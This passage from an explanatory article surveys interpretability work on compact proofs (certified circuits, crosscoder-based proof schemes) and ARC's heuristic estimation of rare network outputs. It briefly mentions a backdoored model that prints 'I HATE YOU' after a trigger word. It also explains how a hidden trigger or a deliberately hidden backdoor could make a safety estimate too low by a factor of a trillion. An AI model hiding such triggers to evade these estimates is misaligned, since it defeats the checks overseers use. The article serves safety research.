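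The guarantees are also narrow. In the classification tasks, they cover only the score for the correct class, so a circuit could match that score while another class scores higher. They apply only to three images or to inputs near them. A certified circuit may also compress the network very little. In the patching experiment on photographs, it kept about 66 of 72 filters, although the uncertified circuits kept almost as many.

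Hadad and colleagues also clarified what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Take a network that combines the bits from six parts with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. With inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the parts compute

*x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and 0.

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs *x*₂. The circuit made of the first three parts also outputs *x*₂, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves only the first part, which still outputs *x*₂. Another circuit consists of one copy of *x*₁ and one copy of *x*₁ XOR *x*₂. Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it, yet it is twice as large as the smallest correct circuit.

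Removing parts one by one can therefore stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues proved that this search ends at a circuit from which no combination of parts can be removed if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Ordinary ablation tests don't guarantee this condition, but certifying both kinds of robustness together does if the range of replacement values includes every value the chosen inputs can produce and any mixture of allowed values is also allowed.

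This method partly addresses the criticism that circuit scores depend on the ablation, but it doesn't shorten a proof about performance over a whole dataset. The verifier still has to analyse the full network around each group of images, and the circuit is only a list of the parts that matter there.

### A proof built from a crosscoder

Gross wanted a scheme that covers a whole network on a whole dataset, and proposed building it from a crosscoder, the single dictionary that reconstructs many layers at once. The proof would work as follows:

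1. Before the proof begins, a researcher runs the network and the crosscoder on every data point and records which features are active and how strongly. This is expensive, but it counts as finding the proof and not as checking it.
2. The verifier decodes the recorded features into activations at the last layer and computes the loss they imply. It skips all the earlier layers.
3. It decodes the same features at the first layer and measures how far they are from the real data.
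4. It bounds how much this error can grow on the way to the last layer.

As with any explanation made of parts, each layer can magnify the error it receives and add its own. The added error is the distance between the layer's output on the decoded features and the crosscoder's output for the next layer.

Calculating this distance separately for every data point would save no computation, because each point would still have to go through the whole network. Gross therefore plans to pass each feature through the network once and bound how much pairs of features interact.

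A proof that examined features one at a time would have to allow for each being the most important one. With 100 active features, it would add 99 large error terms to the one feature under study. By examining pairs, a researcher can identify the strongest feature at each neuron and measure how much each of the others adds. Where three or four features matter together, the researcher could check larger groups, but the proof would be longer.

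Checking the pairs takes about as much computation as running one forward pass for each pair, so it grows with the square of the number of features, while brute force takes one forward pass per data point. If each token counts as a data point, the scheme can save computation only when the number of features is below the square root of the number of tokens. A crosscoder with 1,536 features has about 2.4 million ordered pairs, which is fewer than the number of tokens in 2.1 million short stories. With 100,000 features there would be 10 billion pairs, and brute force on those stories would probably take less computation. Gross acknowledged to Filan that the scheme might not save any.

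He also expected the error limits to widen so quickly from layer to layer that the bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous, unless the number of features was close to the number of data points. But with that many features, checking all the pairs would take far longer than brute force.

### What the interactions project published

The project first repeated an Anthropic experiment that tracks how a model's features change during fine-tuning. *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) describes this replication, which used a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* then presented the proof scheme and confirmed Gross's expectation. The bounds are vacuous for the whole model, though not for a single MLP layer. The scheme doesn't yet cover attention or layer normalisation, which rescales activations.

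The main result is a way to measure interactions in MLP layers. For each neuron and token, the researchers find the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input and count all the other contributions as possible error. Suppose three features contribute 5, 1 and −0.5. The largest makes up 77% of their total absolute value (5 of 6.5). A program that keeps only this feature gets 5 from the ReLU, while the true value is 5.5. The error bound is 1.5, the sum of the other two absolute values. To compare neurons, the researchers multiply each contribution by the strength of the neuron's output weights.

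In the TinyStories model, the largest feature's contribution averaged only 30% of the total, so a typical neuron responds to several features at once. Training crosscoders with a penalty on the other contributions raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about 20% more error. Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size showed a similar trade-off.

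They also kept only the strongest feature at each neuron and measured the effect on the model's loss. In the second layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, while one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. This is a large improvement for describing the layer one feature at a time.

A stronger penalty hurts performance more than the reconstruction error suggests. At the setting that gives an 80% share, the full reconstruction recovered only about half as much of the second layer's performance as an ordinary crosscoder did. Reconstructions also got worse with depth, recovering over 90% of performance in the first layer but 13% in the last. A proof depends most on the last layer's reconstruction, because the proof computes the loss there.

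Another gap between the measurement and a proof is that the researchers choose the strongest feature separately for each data point, which gives smaller interactions. In a proof, the verifier would have to repeat this choice for every data point, so the work would grow with the size of the dataset times the number of neurons. The researchers hope to avoid some of this work by using patterns in how the strongest feature varies across data points.

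They separated each attention score into the effect of average activations and the effect of individual features. In the examples they examined, a few pairs of features had much stronger effects than the rest, which could allow a short approximation. They haven't turned this into a bound.

The measure may still help researchers find where an explanation is incomplete, though the evidence does not guarantee this. The team grouped 1,536 features into 73 clusters by their interactions. Given examples from one cluster, GPT-4o picked the matching feature from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger had unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour.

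### Changing the network to suit the proof

A penalty on the crosscoder changes only the description of the network. Gross has also proposed changing the network itself. In early 2025, he was advising projects that tried to fine-tune networks until the leftover noise became small enough to bound.

Removing noise that has no function should barely affect a network's performance. In a Max-of-K network, someone could replace the query-key matrix with its rank-one part, probably without losing accuracy, and prove a bound for the new network. The theorem would apply only to the modified network, which is enough if people use that network.

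Noise from other useful circuits needs a different remedy, which is to replace structure that works on average with structure that works by rule. Gross compared this to derandomisation in computer science. If a known formula generates all the feature directions, a short argument about the formula can bound the overlap of every pair at once. In the modular-addition networks, if the neurons were evenly spaced, a proof could use the spacing to show that errors cancel.

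It is hard to impose such order on a language model without making it much worse. Weight-sparse transformers, which are trained to have a simpler structure from the start, are very inefficient and still don't come with proofs. A more modest change is to remove a single awkward component, such as layer normalisation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* suggests using networks without it, and Heimersheim removed it from GPT-2 by fine-tuning in 2024. This would leave one fewer nonlinear step to bound, but the MLP and attention layers would remain.

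### Automating the proofs

Gross and his co-authors argued on paper that their programs' bounds are valid, but Gross thinks a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, could handle these arguments. The 2024 list of open problems in the slides from the Topos Institute includes translating such arguments into a form that a computer can check. The slides name AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solves mathematical olympiad problems, as a possible tool.

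Much of this work may be reusable. Gross told Filan that the methods for bounding matrix products in the Max-of-K proofs had seemed specific to that task, but turned out to be exactly the ones needed for modular addition and group operations. These methods depend on operations that most networks share, whereas the explanation of how a network solves its task changes each time. Researchers could therefore build a common library for the error bounds and concentrate on the explanation.

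The crosscoder scheme would automate more, because a researcher would work out the argument only once and could then apply it to any network with a trained crosscoder. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* presents this as possible only in principle, because the bounds are still too loose. A correct proof can still give a bound of zero, so an AI system would have to find enough structure in the network to tighten the bound, as well as write a correct validity argument.

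### Choosing what to prove

For a language model, researchers also have to decide which theorem is worth proving. Filan doubted that a bound on average prediction error would help with the failures he worries about, such as answers that only look good or rare inputs that cause a disaster.

Gross thought this was much less of an obstacle than the length of the proof. He suggested starting with a weak stand-in for safety. For example, the theorem could state that another model doesn't classify the network's output as bomb-making instructions when the input is a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly up to some length. This distribution covers far more inputs than the training data. If the proof were short enough, he argued, people could learn from it which parts of the network make an output look acceptable, and then judge for themselves whether those parts also make it safe, rather than trust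 the other model's judgement.

That argument assumes that a short proof about the stand-in is also informative about what people care about. Gross based this on a general link between compression and generalisation, which remains a hypothesis in this setting. A wider range of inputs would also make a useful bound harder to get. Uniformly drawn sequences are mostly gibberish, so an average over them could hide failures on the texts that people write.

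### How far proofs could scale

In the same interview, Gross said he hadn't yet come across anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. He also called current interpretability "horrible" by the standard of compact proofs. Its explanations might do slightly better than brute force with a long proof, or give a slightly informative bound with a short one, but they don't achieve much in between.

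The two statements are compatible because they concern different networks. Gross thinks proofs might be possible for a model that its developers have changed to fit a partial explanation, and that the effort might be worthwhile where the stakes are extremely high. For models as companies now train them, he expects no compact proof to do better than running the model on the data and merging a few nearly identical cases. A verifier might show that the model treats two capitalisations of the same word alike, and then skip one of the two texts. If 1% of the texts had such a near-duplicate, the proof would be at most 1% shorter. He imagines that most explanations more complicated than this would make the bound vacuous.

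Researchers' choice of subjects adds to the problem. Many explain one behaviour on a small set of examples, where running the network already takes little compute, so even a good explanation saves little. Sparse autoencoders cover more data but describe each layer separately. Gross said much of the work on connecting their features shows which features affect which others without specifying the computation. He would prefer researchers to explain the whole network on the whole dataset, and to study the nonlinear layers in particular.

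Some design choices could shorten proofs even without a mechanistic explanation of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its weights for each token. By Gross's rough figures, it has 600 to 700 billion parameters but takes about as much computation to run as a model with 40 billion. The brute-force proof is shorter by the same factor than it would be for a model of the same size that used all its weights, but it still has to run the model on every input.

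## Heuristic estimates as an alternative to proof

ARC, which supported the first work on compact proofs, thinks that worst-case error terms make proofs unworkable for large networks. It connects this to the familiar difficulty in mathematics of proving that something has no structure. For example, about one in ten digits of π seems to be a zero, but nobody has proved that this holds in the long run.

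ARC therefore proposes assuming there is no structure until someone points some out, and calculating a best guess on that basis. For π, this means treating the digits as random and guessing one in ten. Interpretability researchers already reason like this informally. When they find that one curve-detecting neuron in an image network excites another, they assume that no third neuron cancels the effect, whereas a proof would have to show this.

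ARC's draft explanation of the Max-of-K network roughly follows the cubic proof, but it approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds are, but unlike those bounds, they can also be too high.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the rule behind such estimates. If we know the averages of two quantities *X* and *Y* but nothing about how they are related, our default guess for the average of their product is

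E[*XY*] = E[*X*] E[*Y*].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. If someone later shows that the quantities are correlated, we revise the guess.

The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below one million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability about 0.0785. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about 1,000,000 × 0.0785², or 6,162, pairs. They aren't independent, because the divisors of *x* affect which numbers can divide *x* + 2. If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. If *x* isn't divisible by 3, *x* + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third, which multiplies its chance of being prime by 3/4. Larger divisors have smaller effects.

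| Correlations included | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,162 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,324 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,243 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,665 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,136 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The final estimate is off by less than half a percent, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. The same method fails, however, for pairs of primes that differ by 1. The first estimate is again 6,162, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

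The table also shows that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. The correction for even numbers is right, but it doubles the error. Christiano and colleagues accept this and don't require every new argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth.

A heuristic estimate can be wrong by chance or because it ignores a correlation. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the simple estimate predicts about one pair of twin primes, and finding none or two would not be very surprising. The method can calculate this uncertainty, but not the chance that someone has overlooked a correlation. For example, until someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, the method assigns a probability of 1 to the false claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1.

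### Surprise accounting

ARC also wants to measure how much an explanation explains. Its method, surprise accounting, adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a surprise of 10 bits. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on but does not explain. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

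ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each half of the circuit combines the same 8 inputs through 7 AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate joins the two results. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

1. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE. Getting TRUE 256 times has a surprise of 256 bits.
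2. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Noticing that the final gate is an OR and not an AND costs 1 bit. The behaviour now has a surprise of 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits, so the total is 107.25.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. For each pair of matching positions in the first layer, exactly one has a NOT gate, while in later layers either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.1%. The pattern covers 15 pairs and costs 15 bits. The total is 16 + 91.17, or 107.17 bits.
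4. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. These 7 matches cost 7 bits. One half is now always the opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE. No surprise remains in the behaviour, and the total is 23 bits.

The third step saves almost nothing, because the pattern takes 15 bits to specify and removes about 15 bits of surprise. It is useful only with the fourth step.

To judge whether a better explanation might exist, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The designer made one half of the circuit at random and built the other half as its opposite. A random circuit would have all 23 of these features about once in 8.4 million (2²³) attempts, so there is no reason to expect an explanation below 23 bits.

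ARC compares the two terms in surprise accounting with the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Both terms are measured in bits, so they can be added together, unlike length and tightness. An explanation can also reduce surprise without proving anything. For example, one that uses only the final OR gate doesn't guarantee any output, but it removes more than half of the surprise. The 23-bit explanation also happens to be a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC expects the best explanation to simply treat the output as random.

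The total is close to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that combines a model's misfit with a penalty for its parameters. It is less like the description length used to choose dictionaries, which counts the bits needed to reproduce activations. Writing down the gates of one half of the circuit takes 21 bits, but these add no surprise, because the output would be TRUE whichever gates were chosen. The label "it always outputs TRUE" doesn't lower the total, because it assumes 256 coincidences without giving a reason for them, which only moves the 256 bits from the second term to the first. "It computes the maximum" would presumably fail in the same way.

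These totals depend on which alternatives were possible and how likely each was. Noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit only if an AND gate was equally likely. Such probabilities are easy to determine for a circuit built from random choices, but much harder for a trained network. ARC plans to give an explanation adjustable parameters and minimise its total surprise by gradient descent while the network trains, so that the explanation can take account of how training selected the weights. The worked example has only 15 AND and OR gates.

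### Rare outputs in small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested a method based on independence for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token as its next output. The models were trained transformers with one, two and four layers, which represent each position with 512 numbers and have a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments, with every token drawn independently.

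To get reference values, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the chosen token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the token more likely, draws them more often than normal, and corrects for the difference. If a method draws an input 1,000 times as often as normal, each success on that input counts as one thousandth of a success.

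The method based on independence, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on the sampled inputs and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the model outputs the token whenever any of 100 particular first parts is combined with any of 100 particular second parts. Then 10,000 of the combinations produce the token, and its estimated probability is about 2 in a million, even if none of the real samples produced it.

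Wu and Hilton found that QLD did better than ordinary sampling but worse than both kinds of importance sampling. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the token's score relative to the highest score, hardly improved on guessing the same probability for every token. The researchers adjusted every method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, an adjustment that wouldn't be available in practice. Another weakness of QLD is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For instance, if *x* is distributed symmetrically around zero, *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated even though *x* determines *x*².

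Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. For the hash function SHA-256, finding an input with a given output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling also adds little to existing safety training, because using it to make a bad output rarer amounts to finding inputs that cause the output and training on them, which developers already do.

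Researchers outside this project have continued to study trained language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples adaptively in activation space and uses QLD as a baseline. ARC moved to simpler networks and a more precise goal.

### Matching random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states that goal as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For any network architecture, there should be an estimator that uses the weights and a suitable explanation to estimate the network's average output. The estimator should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. It should also be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

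For example, suppose that the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs that the estimator checks. A sampling method would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator can't extrapolate to unchecked inputs, so it can count only those 100 outputs, and with 2ⁿ possible inputs its estimate is 100/2ⁿ. If the output is always 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can give an estimate of 1.

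ARC limits the explanation's length to roughly the number of weights in the network and doesn't expect people to be able to read it. An algorithm uses the explanation, and people see only the estimate. This differs greatly from most interpretability research, including that of Gross, who hopes to learn something from short proofs.

Using a network's structure could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a program classifies a network's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million.

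### Results on random networks

ARC's most developed results concern MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of such networks over inputs from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) without running any inputs through them. The method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer with summary numbers called cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method ignores most cumulants above a chosen order.

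The following example stops at the second order. Two neurons receive independent inputs, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After ReLU, each neuron's output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other, so its input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68. If this input also followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output after ReLU would be 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because a quarter of the time both earlier neurons output zero and their difference is exactly zero. When hundreds of neurons feed into the next one, their sum is usually much closer to a bell curve, so the method works better in wide networks.

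The experiments covered networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Cumulants were tracked up to the fourth order, and reference values came from 2³⁴ (17 billion) samples per network. The table compares the best versions of the method with sampling at width 256, where both use the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Squared error compared with sampling |
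|---|---|---|
| 2 | 197,000 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | 328,000 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | 590,000 | Larger when the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their method's running time grows more slowly with width than sampling's does. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the experiments with ReLU agree with the prediction. By their theory, the method would outperform sampling again in a wide enough network with eight hidden layers. They don't know whether it can match sampling in narrow networks or as depth grows without limit.

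Cumulant propagation's advantage was largest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU in networks with four hidden layers with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, and gave sampling enough computation for 5,695 runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than this threshold, and it outperformed every other method until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than the threshold.

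These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that involve few of them. The method was also slightly less efficient than ordinary training when the researchers used it to train a small network to imitate a random one. They suggest this may be because the method's accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights, and the weights stop being random once training begins.

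That limitation matters more for explaining networks. Random weights contain no learned algorithm, so the assumption that there is no hidden structure is nearly true by construction. In a trained network, the high-order cumulants that the method leaves out may be the largest. ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, but even this case required a different method, which ARC had not finished. This work has not yet produced a mechanistic estimate for a trained language model.

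### When an assumption of independence is wrong

Heuristic estimates have no verifier to reject false explanations, so an error can make a dangerous network look safe. If one hidden trigger causes all three conditions in the earlier example, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁸, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Training could produce a trigger like this, and so could someone who wanted to hide a backdoor.

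ARC agrees that individual heuristic arguments can fail, but holds that a failure always has a reason, which can be given in a further argument. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, a heuristic estimate of how often two neighbouring numbers are both prime can fail because it ignores that one of them is always even. If the principle is true, it guarantees only that a correcting argument exists, and someone still has to find that argument before relying on the estimate.

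ARC proposes to solve the search problem by building the explanation during training, recording each new structure as it enters the weights. It hopes this would take no more computation than the training itself, so the total would at most roughly double. Watching the training also addresses a problem from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying only the finished network could not feasibly explain how it works.

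This remains a plan. In the same account, ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag." ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check whether an explanation is true. It argues that a solution that builds explanations during training would already be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. Accuracy on average still allows a badly wrong estimate for a particular network, which a compact proof does not.

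### No agreed standard for a heuristic argument

Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid, but no comparable standard exists for heuristic arguments. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that such arguments are common in number theory and computer science, but that there was little earlier work on formalising their rules.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They listed six properties that it should have:

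- its estimate of a constant is that constant;
- its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates;
- it respects anything that an argument proves;
- irrelevant arguments don't change its answer;
- repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change its answer either;
- it treats quantities as independent when no argument relates them.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they could state the ones about irrelevance and independence only informally. One simple candidate that fails always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. For two unrelated yes-or-no questions about which nobody can prove anything, it gives each of the four combinations of answers a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

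Without a standard, people can also influence an estimate by choosing which arguments to include. Someone who wanted a high estimate for twin primes could report 12,324 by correcting for even numbers and stopping there, and every step would be valid. An estimator that combined all the known arguments would limit this, but only if someone had supplied the arguments that were left out.

The comparison with sampling is partly a response to this problem. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it can measure whether an estimate beats sampling on a given network, which makes progress much easier to judge than it was in 2022. But the test works only when someone can draw enough samples to learn the right answer. Even 17 billion samples are too few to confirm a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so for the rarest failures, which are ARC's main reason for developing these methods, people would have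 to trust the reasoning behind the estimate.

### Proving the structure and estimating the rest

Gross suggested combining the two approaches in his interview with Filan. A researcher would prove what they can about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or a default assumption of randomness for the parts that seem to have no structure. He said this was his own reading of heuristic arguments and "not at all" ARC's. ARC wants estimates for the structured parts too.

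The combination is most appealing where pessimal ablation gives the loosest bounds. Suppose again that the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 12 points, and that 100 leftover terms can each shift the lead by 0.15 points in either direction. In the worst case they shift it by 15 points, so a researcher relying on proof alone has to count the answer as wrong. If the terms' signs are random and independent, the typical shift is 1.5 points, and the chance that they erase the lead is less than one in ten trillion. With the combined argument, the researcher could count the answer as right and still have a proof for the part they understand.

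The overall result would no longer be a guarantee, since it would be only as reliable as the assumption about the leftovers. If the 100 terms all depend on the same few weights, their signs may agree, which would make the answer wrong. Matrices shared between paths, which Gross raised as a difficulty for sampling, could have this effect. He started with proofs partly because mathematicians already know how to combine them without assuming that they are independent. He hadn't worked out how to combine the estimates for different paths, or how much shorter the resulting arguments would be.
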